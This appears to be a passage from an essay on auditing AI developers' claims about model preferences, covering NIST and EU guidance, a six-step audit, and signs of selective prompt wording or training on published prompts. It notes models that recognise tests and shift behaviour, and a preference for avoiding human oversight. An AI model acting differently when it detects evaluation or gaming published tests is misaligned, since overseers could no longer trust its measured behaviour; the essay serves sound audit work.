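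The US standards institute, NIST, released a draft of its own guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invites comments until the end of March. The network's guidance, published in July, still refers to the draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft as focusing on capabilities, although many of its practices also suit other properties of a model, such as robustness. The draft acknowledges that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format and that changes in format can shift results. The Princeton researchers ask it to go further, with repeated runs, reworded prompts and a report of how much the results change.

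In a second document, AI 800-3, which concerns statistical models, NIST distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It finds that two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. An interval for the wordings in a study differs from an interval for all such wordings in the same way. On a separate page about measurement, NIST adds that honest claims about AI systems have to include their uncertainty, and that some benchmark results are reported without error bars.

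The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets requirements for developers who sign it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four categories of risk that the code emphasizes: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Preferences are not a separate category, but a preference for avoiding human oversight would be relevant to loss of control.

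According to the network, the code requires model evaluations to be reproducible and valid both internally and outside the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code as also requiring signatories to use methods strong enough to avoid underestimating a model, such as prompt engineering. Searching for the prompt that gets the most out of a model makes sense when measuring a dangerous ability, but when measuring a preference, it would produce whichever answer the searcher was looking for.

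### An audit in six steps

An audit of a preference claim can follow these steps.

1. Write down the exact claim, then obtain the full prompts, the settings and the answers for each option order. If the developer won't provide them, the audit should report that.
2. Rerun a sample with the published prompts. Some comparisons should be a random draw and others should be the ones behind the headline. For a share near 90% with 50 answers in each run, the two results should usually agree within about 12 points.
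3. Have people who haven't seen the results write new wordings, check that they ask the same question, and fix the list before running any of them.
4. Ask the published and new wordings equally often, in both option orders.
5. Compute the average and its interval from the new wordings alone, with each wording as one observation.
6. Find where the headline wording falls among the new ones.

Suppose a developer reports that its model chooses $3,000 over a car in 90% of answers, based on one wording. The auditor reruns that wording and gets 88%, so the figure is reproducible. The auditor then tries 19 new wordings and gets an average of 62%, with a standard deviation of 22 points and an interval for the average from 51% to 73%. The new results still support the claim that the model prefers the money on average, though the lower end of the interval is barely above 50%, and the average is well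 below the reported 90%.

In this example, one new wording gives a higher share than the headline wording, which therefore ranks second of 20. An ordinary wording would rank first or second by chance one time in ten, so this rank is not strong evidence that the developer selected the headline wording. An ordinary wording would rank first one time in 20, or one time in eight with only seven new wordings, so a small audit can't provide much evidence about selection. As with other extreme results, the comparison should use only the answers from the rerun.

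Outsiders could not follow these steps for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not make the model generally available. The card also summarises only ten of the 3,600 tasks. An auditor can instead write the new wordings and ask the developer to run them and return every answer, including refusals. The EU code may offer another route, since it requires independent external evaluators. However, the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes exemptions for models similarly safe to one that already complies and for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator.

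### Signs of selective choice

Reproducing a published result does not rule out that the developer picked the wording that gave the highest number. Suppose a model has no preference on average, but its choice share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer who tries ten wordings and publishes the highest result will typically report about 65%. Anyone who reruns that prompt will get nearly the same result, so only testing other wordings can reveal the selection.

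The network advises evaluators to refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. This is good advice for capability tests, where it keeps evaluators from fitting a prompt to particular questions. It offers less protection for value profiles, because a wording that makes the model favor cash will probably do so on both sets of questions.

The best evidence of selection is the record of what the developer tried. The network recommends keeping such a record and agreeing on the research approach before collecting data. When no record exists, an auditor has to rely on weaker signs:

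- The headline wording favours the developer's claim more than nearly all new wordings do, and this happens for several unrelated claims with separately written prompts.
- The default framing changed between two reports without an explanation, and the change improved the result.
- The published prompt contains an unusual phrase, and removing it moves the share toward an even split.

Each sign has innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic's default welfare framing produces a rate 24 points above the neutral one, but Anthropic may have chosen it because telling the model who is asking seemed honest. Anthropic also published both figures, and a developer hiding a selective choice would have left out the neutral result.

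### Signs of training on the published prompts

A developer can also train a model on the published prompts, or the prompts can enter its training data from the internet. The model then gives the desired answer to those prompts without a matching change in its other answers. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that the measured effect of their training shrank when they replaced numbered options with letters.

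To detect this, an auditor compares published and new wordings on two models, one trained before publication and one after. Suppose the older model accepts human oversight in 80% of answers to the published wordings and 79% of answers to the new ones. The newer model's figures are 94% and 81%, so the gap has grown from 1 point to 13. Training that changed the preference generally would have raised both figures by similar amounts. The auditor needs the older model because the published wordings may have led to more acceptance from the start.

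A model may also recognise a test without having seen its prompts before. The network warns that behaviour can shift when the input suggests an evaluation. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 comments significantly more often than earlier models on being tested, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Scenarios built from real coding sessions were indistinguishable from the sessions themselves by one of Anthropic's two measures. Auditors can therefore put some of their new wordings inside requests from real use, and report those results separately because the context has changed as well as the wording.

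### Open prompts and held-back prompts

Publishing the prompts lets readers repeat the test and judge whether the prompts are all versions of the same question, but it also lets developers train models on them. Keeping the prompts secret prevents this, but readers then have to trust that the auditor didn't write slanted questions. Official testing is moving partly toward secrecy. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle both images and text.

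Keeping prompts secret is riskier when measuring preferences than when measuring abilities. An expert panel can confirm that a hidden mathematics problem has the right answer, but readers may reasonably disagree with the panel about whether a hidden wording is neutral.

A sensible compromise is to draw 40 wordings from one population, publish a random 20 and hold back the rest. The auditor also publishes a digital fingerprint of the hidden list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the list. Both halves should give similar averages. But with a standard deviation of 19 points between wordings, the two averages can differ by about 12 points by chance, so detecting smaller effects still requires a comparison with an older model.

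Held-back prompts may not stay secret after an audit, because running them through a developer's own service can leave copies in its logs. The auditor therefore needs either an agreement that the developer won't keep the queries or a new set of prompts for each audit. Once a set has been used, the auditor can publish it so that readers can check whether the questions were fair.
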